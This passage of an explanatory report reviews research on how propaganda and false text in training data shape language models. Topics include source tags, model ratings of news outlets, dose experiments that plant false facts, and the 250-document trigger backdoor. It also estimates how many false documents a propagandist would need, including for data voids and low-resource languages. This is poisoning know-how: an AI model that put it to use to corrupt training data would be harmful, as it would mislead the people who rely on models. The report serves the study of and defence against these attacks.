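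The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. All the statements were correct, whichever tag they carried. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about aliases whose statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and increased with model size.

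Real outlets publish both true and false statements, so the researchers also varied how often the statements with each tag were true. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model treated them alike. When 95% of the statements with the reliable tag were true, and only 5% of those with the unreliable tag, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false statements more than the unreliable tag's true ones. This suggests that a model could be more likely to learn a state agency's false story if a mostly accurate newspaper reprints it.

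Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain one result, which does not fit their other results. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They also used only toy datasets. A "reliable" source here is one that agrees with the rest of the training data, so in a data void it could be the propaganda site. They warn that widespread conspiracy theories could appear consistent enough to mislead a model in this way.

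Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether labels help a model find the useful part of a corpus. They trained models on biographies of invented people. An eighth of the text was about people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk about people picked from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared no more than once. The junk cut the amount the models stored about the first group by up to a factor of 20, compared with training without junk. When a special token preceded every useful biography, the loss was only a factor of two, although the training data didn't explain what the token meant.

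The facts in this experiment's junk text were too rare to be worth storing, but they were not false. When the researchers replaced the junk with many variations on the lives of just 1,000 people, the new text did no harm. The models had learned to recognise text that repeats the same information, as does a propaganda site that tells one story in hundreds of wordings.

Both experiments used artificial data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training gave 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240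 billion to reach 56.7.

The model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, which is weak evidence that the labels made it more truthful. Ordinary training on more data raised the score to 37.8, and with only 817 questions and one training run per method, chance could explain the 3.3-point rise.

A further test suggests that the benefit has little to do with reputation. Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, so that all Wikipedia pages carried the same meaningless code, and the average was again 56.7. Labels describing each page's topic gave an average of 56.6. Apparently the labels only had to show which pages belonged together. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may organise the text better without learning anything about its quality.

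It did learn what kind of text to expect from each site. On a common-sense test, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the question followed the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% when the question followed that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Adding a suitable address to each benchmark barely changed a normally trained model's average, which went from 55.7 to 55.8.

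Later papers report different results on whether quality labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores sped up training about as much as addresses did when the scores were fine-grained enough. These gains are in general ability and don't show whether a labelled model would stop repeating a bad source's claims.

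The most direct evidence on whether models learn which sources to trust is discouraging. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flag a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the work, this also happened when the documents attributed the claim to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Even when the documents named the real winner, the models affirmed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

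This seems to conflict with the Pythia result, perhaps because a model learns to discount a source much more readily from its record of errors than from a warning. Pythia had seen about 1,000 aliases matched to the wrong person under the unreliable tag before the researchers tested it on new ones. The models in the later experiment had seen only a description of the source as unreliable. Nobody has tested this explanation with real news sites, whose errors are rarer and harder to detect than those of a tag that is always wrong.

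### How well models rate news outlets

Trained models contain a good deal of information about which outlets are reliable. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 for each. They compared the scores with a composite of expert ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.50 between models and experts, and 0.79 between pairs of models.

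The models therefore share opinions that the experts don't. The models come from three companies, so similar training text is a likely reason, though the paper doesn't test this.

The models had particular trouble with obscure sites. Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, received a score from all nine models. Larger models more often declined to rate sites they lacked information about, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A new propaganda site with a bland name would be just as hard for a model to identify.

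Yang and Menczer also found that all the models favoured liberal outlets by default in their ratings of 2,683 sites with a known American audience. Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings strongly towards that party's outlets.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the easier task of classifying 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. Some models reached these rates partly by labeling outlets unreliable too often. GPT-4o mini gave that label to 32% of the outlets NewsGuard rates reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick to 35%.

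Even among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones, so differences in NewsGuard's verdicts can't explain the gap. Loru and colleagues think the models may have learned from their training data to associate right-wing vocabulary with misinformation. A developer who used such a model to filter a corpus would remove some reliable conservative journalism along with the misinformation.

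With only an outlet's web address, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it also had the outlet's homepage. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79. Much of the judgement must therefore come from what the models had already learned about the outlets, plausibly from text about them such as encyclopedia entries and media criticism. A model could learn RT's reputation from such text and RT's claims from RT's own articles, with nothing in the articles to connect the claims to the reputation.

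### Rating a source and discounting it

A model that can rate a source's reliability may still repeat claims from it. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this by giving models documents labelled with web addresses and telling the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. GPT-4o wrote most of the documents, which describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site or an anonymous conspiracy theorist. Because the subjects don't exist, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of them.

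In the first task, the only document with an answer came from a source no careful reader would use, so the correct response was "I don't know". In the second, a good source and a bad one gave different numbers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from a good source and a bad one. The table shows how often each model failed. Each range shows how the failure rate varied across sources, excluding Reddit, which the researchers consider potentially trustworthy.

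| Model | Only a bad source has the answer | Good and bad sources conflict | Bad source's fact gets into the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, usually chose the better source when two disagreed. When it had only the bad source, it almost always repeated that source's answer. In one summary, Gemini's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, but the summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction. The instruction to ignore such sources was explicit, so a misunderstanding of what the user wanted can't explain these failures.

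Ahdritz and Kleiman also took 413 pairs of real articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted contradictory versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%, both more often than with the invented documents. In most of its failures, Gemini answered "I don't know", which is less harmful than repeating the wrong detail. The researchers suggest that real news articles resemble each other in style, which makes the unreliable ones harder to spot.

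*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that models favor the more credible source when two conflict. It presented the facts in tables to reduce the influence of style. The models' stated preferences differed considerably from the ones they acted on.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how far a single source moves a model's answer. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They told it that a news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and the site was one of 132 that ranged from reliable to unreliable and from famous to obscure. They ran nearly 670,000 such trials on 13 models.

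A model that takes reliability into account should move further for a more reliable site. The correlation between the size of the move and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. In comparisons of a more and a less reliable site on the same question with the same distortion, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They responded slightly more to a site's popularity, with an average correlation of 0.07, against 0.03 for reliability.

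It may be partly reasonable for the models not to weigh sources by reliability. The reliable sites' figures were wrong as often as the others', so a model that can already answer correctly should ignore both. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, kept 92% of its correct answers when given a wrong figure. But the models also answered many questions wrongly at first, and a source's reliability should have mattered on those questions. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but not at weighing sources.

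Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site before answering again, to test whether they rated sites inaccurately or failed to use their ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The distance the models moved their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used those ratings only in part. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the moves and the experts' scores to 0.09, which is still very low.

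These tests cover text that a model reads while answering, with the source named. Training is a harder case, because the name is usually missing and the model can't be asked to rate the source first. Training can also leave a model using a claim that it can recognise as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on generated documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly describes RT as a propaganda outlet could still give RT's version of the Kerch Strait incident when a question doesn't mention RT.

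## How many false documents it takes to change an answer

Researchers can measure how much false text it takes to change a model's answer by planting a known amount in its training data. This amount, the dose, is the number of training documents that carry the false claim, or their share of the text. Doses that changed answers range from 100 short passages to thousands of documents, because the experiments differ in when the model trains on the false text, what else it trains on and how the researchers test it.

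The cheapest method is to train a finished model further. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on short texts about 52 simple facts. Some texts gave the true answer and the others a false one, such as Marseille as the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues, who taught a Llama model the false law of gravity, varied the number of documents per falsehood from 500 to 40,000. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight models false capitals and trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australian bushfires.

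Training a model from scratch with the false text mixed in is more realistic but far more expensive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false comparisons, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions about rival brands, such as that Citroën is better than Renault. Alber and colleagues (2025), in a *Nature Medicine* study, planted false medical articles. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that made models produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

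| Experiment | Models | When the model got the false text | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | After pretraining | 10%, 50%, and 90% or more of the added text | 5–9%, 27–33%, and over 55% of answers false |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | After post-training | 2,000 to 10,000 documents per falsehood | Model usually starts to affirm the falsehood |
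| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5 to 48 billion | After pretraining, or after post-training | 1,000 statements per falsehood | False capital preferred in 96–100% of direct tests |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | One Qwen3.5 model | Further training | 100 passages, 1.76% of the added text | 15 of 36 answers assert arson arrests |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | During pretraining | 0.1% of tokens, for 100 comparisons | Bias towards the planted answers remains after post-training |
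| Graf and colleagues | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | During pretraining | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens, for one pair of brands | Largest model favours the brand 11–19 points more often, but only 2–3 points more after post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | A model trained on 100 billion tokens | During pretraining | 2,000 articles, 0.001% of tokens | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | During pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |

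The results are not all on the same scale because some researchers judged what the models wrote, while others compared the probabilities a model gave to a true and a false answer. The two methods can give different results. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found answers that stated the false capital even though the model gave the true one a higher probability.

### Why the most recent text counts for so much

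In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the answers roughly followed the mix of true and false text. At most doses, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither option. If the figure was 30%, then 7% to 13% of the remaining answers were false when a tenth of the added text was false, and 39% to 47% were false when half of it was. A model that knew nothing except the added text, and copied its frequencies, would score 10% and 50%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for doses from 50% upwards, but its results section reports this only for doses of 90% or more.)

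The models had already learned the true answers in pretraining, where Paris must appear as the capital of France many thousands of times, but that earlier text had surprisingly little influence. When all the added text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens (a few pages) per fact. Text apparently has much more effect when it is concentrated at the end of training than when it is scattered through pretraining. A propagandist would therefore probably need more false text than experiments of this kind suggest.

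The added text covered only the 52 facts, so "10% false" means that a tenth of the documents on those subjects were false, not a tenth of a whole corpus.

During training, the models' preferences often stayed the same for a long time and then switched quickly. A dose of false documents that seems to do nothing may therefore be just below the level at which the answer changes, so extrapolating from small doses to larger ones is risky.

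### Plausible falsehoods need fewer documents

Slocum and colleagues trained a Llama model only on documents that supported the false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually began to affirm the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is hundreds of times the amount per fact at which Qwen's preferences began to shift. The Llama model was at least ten times larger than Qwen, and it had to affirm the claim in open-ended answers, which is a harder test than a visible shift in preference. The training methods also differed, and nobody has run both experiments on the same model to see which difference matters most.

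The number of documents needed depended on how believable the claim was. By 10,000 documents, the model readily affirmed conceivable falsehoods, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, like the false law of gravity, the model's rate of agreement kept rising up to 40,000 documents. Across 24 falsehoods, the probability that the original model gave to the false option predicted much of the difference in how successfully the documents instilled each one, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

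The most plausible falsehoods were also the hardest to detect from the model's internal activity. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using that activity. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which its earlier training text didn't cover. A false story about breaking news would pose a similar problem if a crawler collected it before accurate reports appeared.

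Churina and colleagues found that answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised facts or facts tied to a date, which seems to conflict with the previous result. But they had chosen plausible false answers for every question, so familiarity with the subject may matter less than whether the false answer is believable. The two experiments leave it unclear how much being well known protects a fact.

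When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, the model affirmed the false claims about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with each other. An RT article that mentions a false claim once, in its twelfth paragraph, therefore probably has less effect than one of these documents, which researchers generated to reinforce the claim.

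Repeated copies can substitute for new documents if the claim is plausible. With the total amount of training held constant, the model learned plausible falsehoods about as well from a small set of documents repeated several times as from a larger set of distinct ones. But for one very implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. An English state media article appears almost four times on average in FineWeb, so 500 articles with the same plausible claim could have an effect closer to that of 2,000.

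In a newer experiment, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about 40 false facts. Each document followed a label in the prompt that stated its fact. They then put new false facts in the label and counted how often the model went along with them. Because this measures the model's response to facts stated in the prompt, it doesn't show that far fewer false documents are enough to change an answer.

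| Documents per training fact | Answers that accept a new false fact | Answers that accept it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

Belief in new facts rose little beyond about 100 documents per training fact. But the model never trained on documents about the new facts, so the table shows how readily it learned to accept the label, not how many documents it takes to teach a claim. Adding more training facts helped more than adding documents about each one. With 100 documents per fact, belief in new facts on simple questions rose from 65% with 100 training facts to 86% with 10,000. When Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to absorb a single falsehood without any label, they used 10,000 documents, the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues found.

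### Whether the effect survives post-training

A false claim learned in pretraining reaches users only if it survives post-training. Slocum and colleagues couldn't test this because they started with an already post-trained model. Both teams that planted beliefs during pretraining did test it, and their results differ.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or about a million tokens per comparison if split equally. After post-training on example answers and then on preferences between answers, models of every size, up to 7 billion parameters, still tended towards the planted answers. The largest model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

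Graf and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared, especially in larger models. This table shows how many percentage points more often models with planted text preferred the promoted brand than models of the same size without it. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens in the first group.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
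| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 million tokens that promoted a single brand, roughly 50 times as many tokens as Zhang and colleagues used per comparison, so a lower token count doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The two teams' different post-training data could explain it, but neither team tested this. The size of the disagreement is also hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues report their effects mainly in charts.

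The format of the planted text may matter more for propaganda. Both teams mainly used short dialogues between a user and an assistant, which resemble the chats in post-training. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the planted text worked just as well before post-training, but afterwards its effect was only 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 points in the largest. News articles look even less like a chat, so post-training might suppress much of what a model learned from them. However, the experiment tested only brand preferences, in models that are tiny by current standards.

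Alber and colleagues tested text closer to real misinformation by adding AI-written false medical articles to The Pile, an open training corpus. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The size of this effect depends on whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful before, a relative increase would bring that to 10.5%, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

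NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, says in its summary that they injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. This is probably a mistake, because outsiders can't change GPT-4's pretraining data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, says the researchers altered a training dataset.

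NYU Langone reported that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the altered models. This is plausible, since a broad test contains few questions on any one false claim. Tian and Rizoiu found the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where a Qwen3.5 model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points lower than one trained on the true capitals. Developers who check a new model only with such benchmarks could easily miss false answers about one subject.

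### Why 250 documents are not enough to plant a belief

The figure of 250 documents, often mentioned in news about this research, comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models to produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. One of the planted documents, shown in Anthropic's account of the study, starts with a normal sentence about plant cells, followed by the trigger and a string of random words. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

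The trigger was a phrase that researchers had made up, so ordinary documents didn't contain it, and practically every document that did continued with gibberish. The billions of other tokens didn't train the model to predict anything else after the trigger. A false claim about laboratories in Ukraine, by contrast, would compete with every accurate document on the subject. If there were 10,000 accurate ones, 250 false ones would make up 2.4% of the total.

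Making a model produce gibberish is also easy, because any random text counts as success. To plant a false claim, someone has to make the model give one particular wrong answer to a question worded in many different ways. And the gibberish appears only if the prompt includes the trigger, which someone asking about Ukraine would never type by chance.

Planted behaviour can also fade. Souly and colleagues taught another model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that persistence depended on the behaviour. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training at a dose of 0.001% of tokens, while one meant to make it obey harmful requests did not measurably survive at 0.1%. They tested false beliefs only at 0.1%, so the result at 0.001% can't be applied to propaganda either.

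One part of the finding, that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus, may apply more widely. Data from Graf and colleagues give this some support. At a dose of 0.001%, the planted text moved the smallest model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. The largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, so the same percentage gave it 20 times as many planted tokens. The effects are closer when the models get similar numbers of planted tokens. About 260,000 tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter one by 11.1. The match is rougher for some other pairs.

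For a contested claim, though, a larger corpus usually contains more accurate documents on the subject as well as more unrelated text. A fixed number of false documents would then make up a smaller share of the documents on that subject. Neither experiment tested this, because no accurate text mentions a made-up trigger, and ordinary web pages probably contain few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault.

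### From a false answer to a false decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They trained each model on 1,000 statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then had it play a guessing game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" They then applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities.

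In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average. But the rule picked it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Part of the gap between the direct tests and the games comes from the game itself, because the rule can correct one wrong answer in seven, but the gap also appears in single questions. When the true and false capitals were in different groups, the smallest model chose the false capital's group 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

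The models may have learned a sentence without connecting it to what else they knew. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were no better than paraphrases at changing direct answers, but much better at getting a model to use the false claim in related tasks. If this holds for propaganda, a slogan repeated word for word would mainly affect answers to direct questions, while a story told through interviews, analyses and news reports could also affect the advice a model gives.

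Training on false statements also led models to pick wrong cities other than the planted capital. One model's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, although it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The rule can select a third city when some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. Later training on the true capitals did not always help. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than chance. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%.

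### The bushfire posts

The most realistic of these experiments used a false story that had spread on social media. During the Australian fires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the false claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Thirteen of the 15 false answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. The numbers are small, and the three training runs ranged from 2 to 8 false answers out of 12, but even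 the lowest count was higher than in any run with neutral text.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. The other eight said that police had arrested 133, 18 or 13 people, so someone checking only for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

The researchers then wrote new passages to find out which part of the posts had taught the model the story. They varied the number of people (24 or 183) and whether those people were "charged" over deliberately lit fires or "arrested for arson".

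| Wording in the training text | Number in the training text | Answers that assert arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Charged | 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Charged | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the wording, and the model learned the false account even from passages with the right number. Much propaganda also puts correct figures in a false account, so a fact-checker who compared only the figures would miss the falsehood. For example, a Russian report on the Kerch Strait incident could correctly say that Russia detained 24 sailors and still teach a model that they had crossed the border illegally.

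With further training, the model repeated the false number less often but still tended to overestimate. Asked how many people police had charged with lighting fires deliberately, it initially answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies, and later in only 3 of 48. Each reply was also checked against two thresholds, 50 and 100, both of which are above the true number. The replies failed 78 of 96 checks at first and 86 of 96 later. The posts don't explain all of these failures, because a model trained on neutral text, without the posts, failed 68 of 96 checks and often guessed 133.

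### How these doses compare with real propaganda

State media can produce thousands of articles on a favourite theme. FineWeb contains 105,579 distinct RT articles. If 2% of them repeated the same claim, about 2,100 articles would contain it, just within the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw beliefs take hold. Repeated copies would raise the number. Claims about a single event are likely to appear in far fewer documents. DFRLab found at least 17 captures in Common Crawl of the RT article on American biological weapons laboratories. Other outlets carried the same story, but reaching 2,000 documents would take more than a hundred times that number.

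False documents seem less of a threat when measured as a share of the training text than when counted. Alber and colleagues planted 2,000 articles, or 0.001% of their training text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, such as FineWeb, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of the same length. A propagandist with a few thousand articles could be close to the amount needed if the number matters, but far below it if the share does. For contested claims, the share of documents on the same subject is probably a better guide than the total number or the share of the whole corpus.

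If the results from Churina and colleagues carried over to ordinary pretraining, a propagandist targeting a subject with 10,000 accurate documents would need about 1,100 false ones to make up a tenth of the total, and the model would then give the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The propagandist would need 90,000 false documents, nine-tenths of the total, to get the false answer more than half the time. In a data void with only 200 accurate documents, 1,800 false ones would make up the same share. This calculation is crude, but it shows why a campaign that fails on a famous war could still succeed on an obscure laboratory.

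Graf and colleagues point out that it may be easier to saturate the web in languages with little text. FineWeb-2 has only 238,000 pages in Turkmen, so 2,000 false pages would be 0.8% of the total, and there might be very few accurate pages on the same subject. A falsehood learned in one language may not fully carry over to others. Churina and colleagues found that the false answers transferred imperfectly when they translated the questions.

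Deciding which documents to count as false can be hard. Mayne and colleagues found that models can absorb a claim from documents that explicitly call it false, so even accurate fact checks might add to the effect of the false documents. A report that says "Russia claims" without giving the other side could do the same. Accurate background text about a laboratory's real work, however, counts against a false story about the laboratory even if it never mentions the accusation.

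None of these experiments pretrained a large model on a real propaganda claim mixed with the accurate reporting that would normally surround it, then turned that model into an assistant. The bushfire study used real posts but added them at the end of training, while the pretraining studies used invented text. Waight and colleagues trained a model further on text scripted by the Chinese state, but measured how favourable its answers became, not whether they were true.

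## How state and partisan media shift a model's answers

The experiments on dose counted models' false answers, mostly after training on invented claims. Research on real state media has mostly measured whether such text makes a model's answers more favourable to the government behind it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, Nature) is the largest such project and links six studies. Five are mainly about China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

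The Chinese text the researchers traced, which they call state-coordinated media, comes from two collections. One has about 531,000 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought through officially approved content.

| Study | Method | Main result | Kind of evidence |
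|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the Chinese part of an open corpus for state-coordinated wording | 1.64% of documents match | Descriptive |
| 2 | Ask commercial models to finish phrases from state-coordinated media | They finish 3% to almost 10% | Descriptive |
| 3 | Train an open model further on scripted news | More favourable than the base model almost 80% of the time | Causal, for this model |
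| 4 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Annotators find the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time | Causal for the prompt's language, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeat Study 4 with real users' questions | Same direction | As in Study 4 |
| 6 | Compare 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | Less freedom goes with more favourable answers in the national language | Correlational |

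Only Study 3 changes the training text and holds everything else constant, so it is the only direct test of whether state media cause the shift. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

None of the six studies scored answers for accuracy. In Studies 4 to 6, the judges picked the answer that reflected more positively on a country, institution or leader, and Study 3 used a similar test. Some of the questions, such as whether Mao Zedong was a great leader, cannot be fact-checked. Others, such as whether China's local elections are fair, can be checked against evidence, but the scoring did not distinguish false answers from merely polite ones.

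### State-coordinated wording in the corpus

For Study 1, the researchers cut each document into overlapping strings of five words and compared the strings. If each string appears only once in a document, their measure works out as:

similarity = strings in both documents ÷ √(strings in the first × strings in the second)

The researchers counted a scripted article and a web page as a match if the pair scored 0.2 or more. Suppose the article has 400 strings and the page has 900. The square root of 400 × 900 is 600, so a score of 0.2 requires 120 shared strings, or 30% of the article's. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

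A match therefore shows only that a page contains some state-coordinated wording. Most matched pages share only passages with the articles, and many are collections of unrelated items. The figure of 1.64%, or 3.1 million documents, doesn't measure the share of tokens that the state wrote.

The share is much higher on political subjects. Between 3.3% and 24% of the pages that mention Chinese leaders and political institutions match, depending on the subject, and the share is highest for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about football and the weather match at about the average rate. Some of the overlap on politics is unavoidable, since even a critical report on a plenum may quote the official statement at length.

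Only 12.2% of the matching documents come from a Chinese government domain or one of 3,383 known mainland news sites, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. The list of sites is incomplete, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, but a developer who blocked every listed site would still keep most of the matching pages. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and less from newspapers printing government scripts.

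The researchers also compare the total with Chinese Wikipedia. Matching documents outnumber pages from the Wikipedia domain by 41 to 1, but the ratio fell to about 12 to 1 when they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way as for the state's. The second comparison is fairer because it includes copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's companion website, gives the match rate for each of the five collections that make up CulturaX. The highest is 2.1%, in mC4, the multilingual version of C4.

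### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Study 2 looked for signs of it in the models' output. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' endings with the real ones. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other web phrases.

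The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending was close enough to the real one. They divided the number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other by the length of the longer ending, and accepted results below 0.4. For example, one real phrase ends with countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model's version, about countries that want to develop while keeping their own unique culture, scored 0.37 and counted as memorised. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the memorised phrases remained.

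The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary web phrases, even though the state phrases were harder to predict. The researchers looked up the openings of both sets in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6.5% of the state phrases' openings had a single ending in the sample, compared with 44% for the ordinary web phrases, which include many copyright notices.

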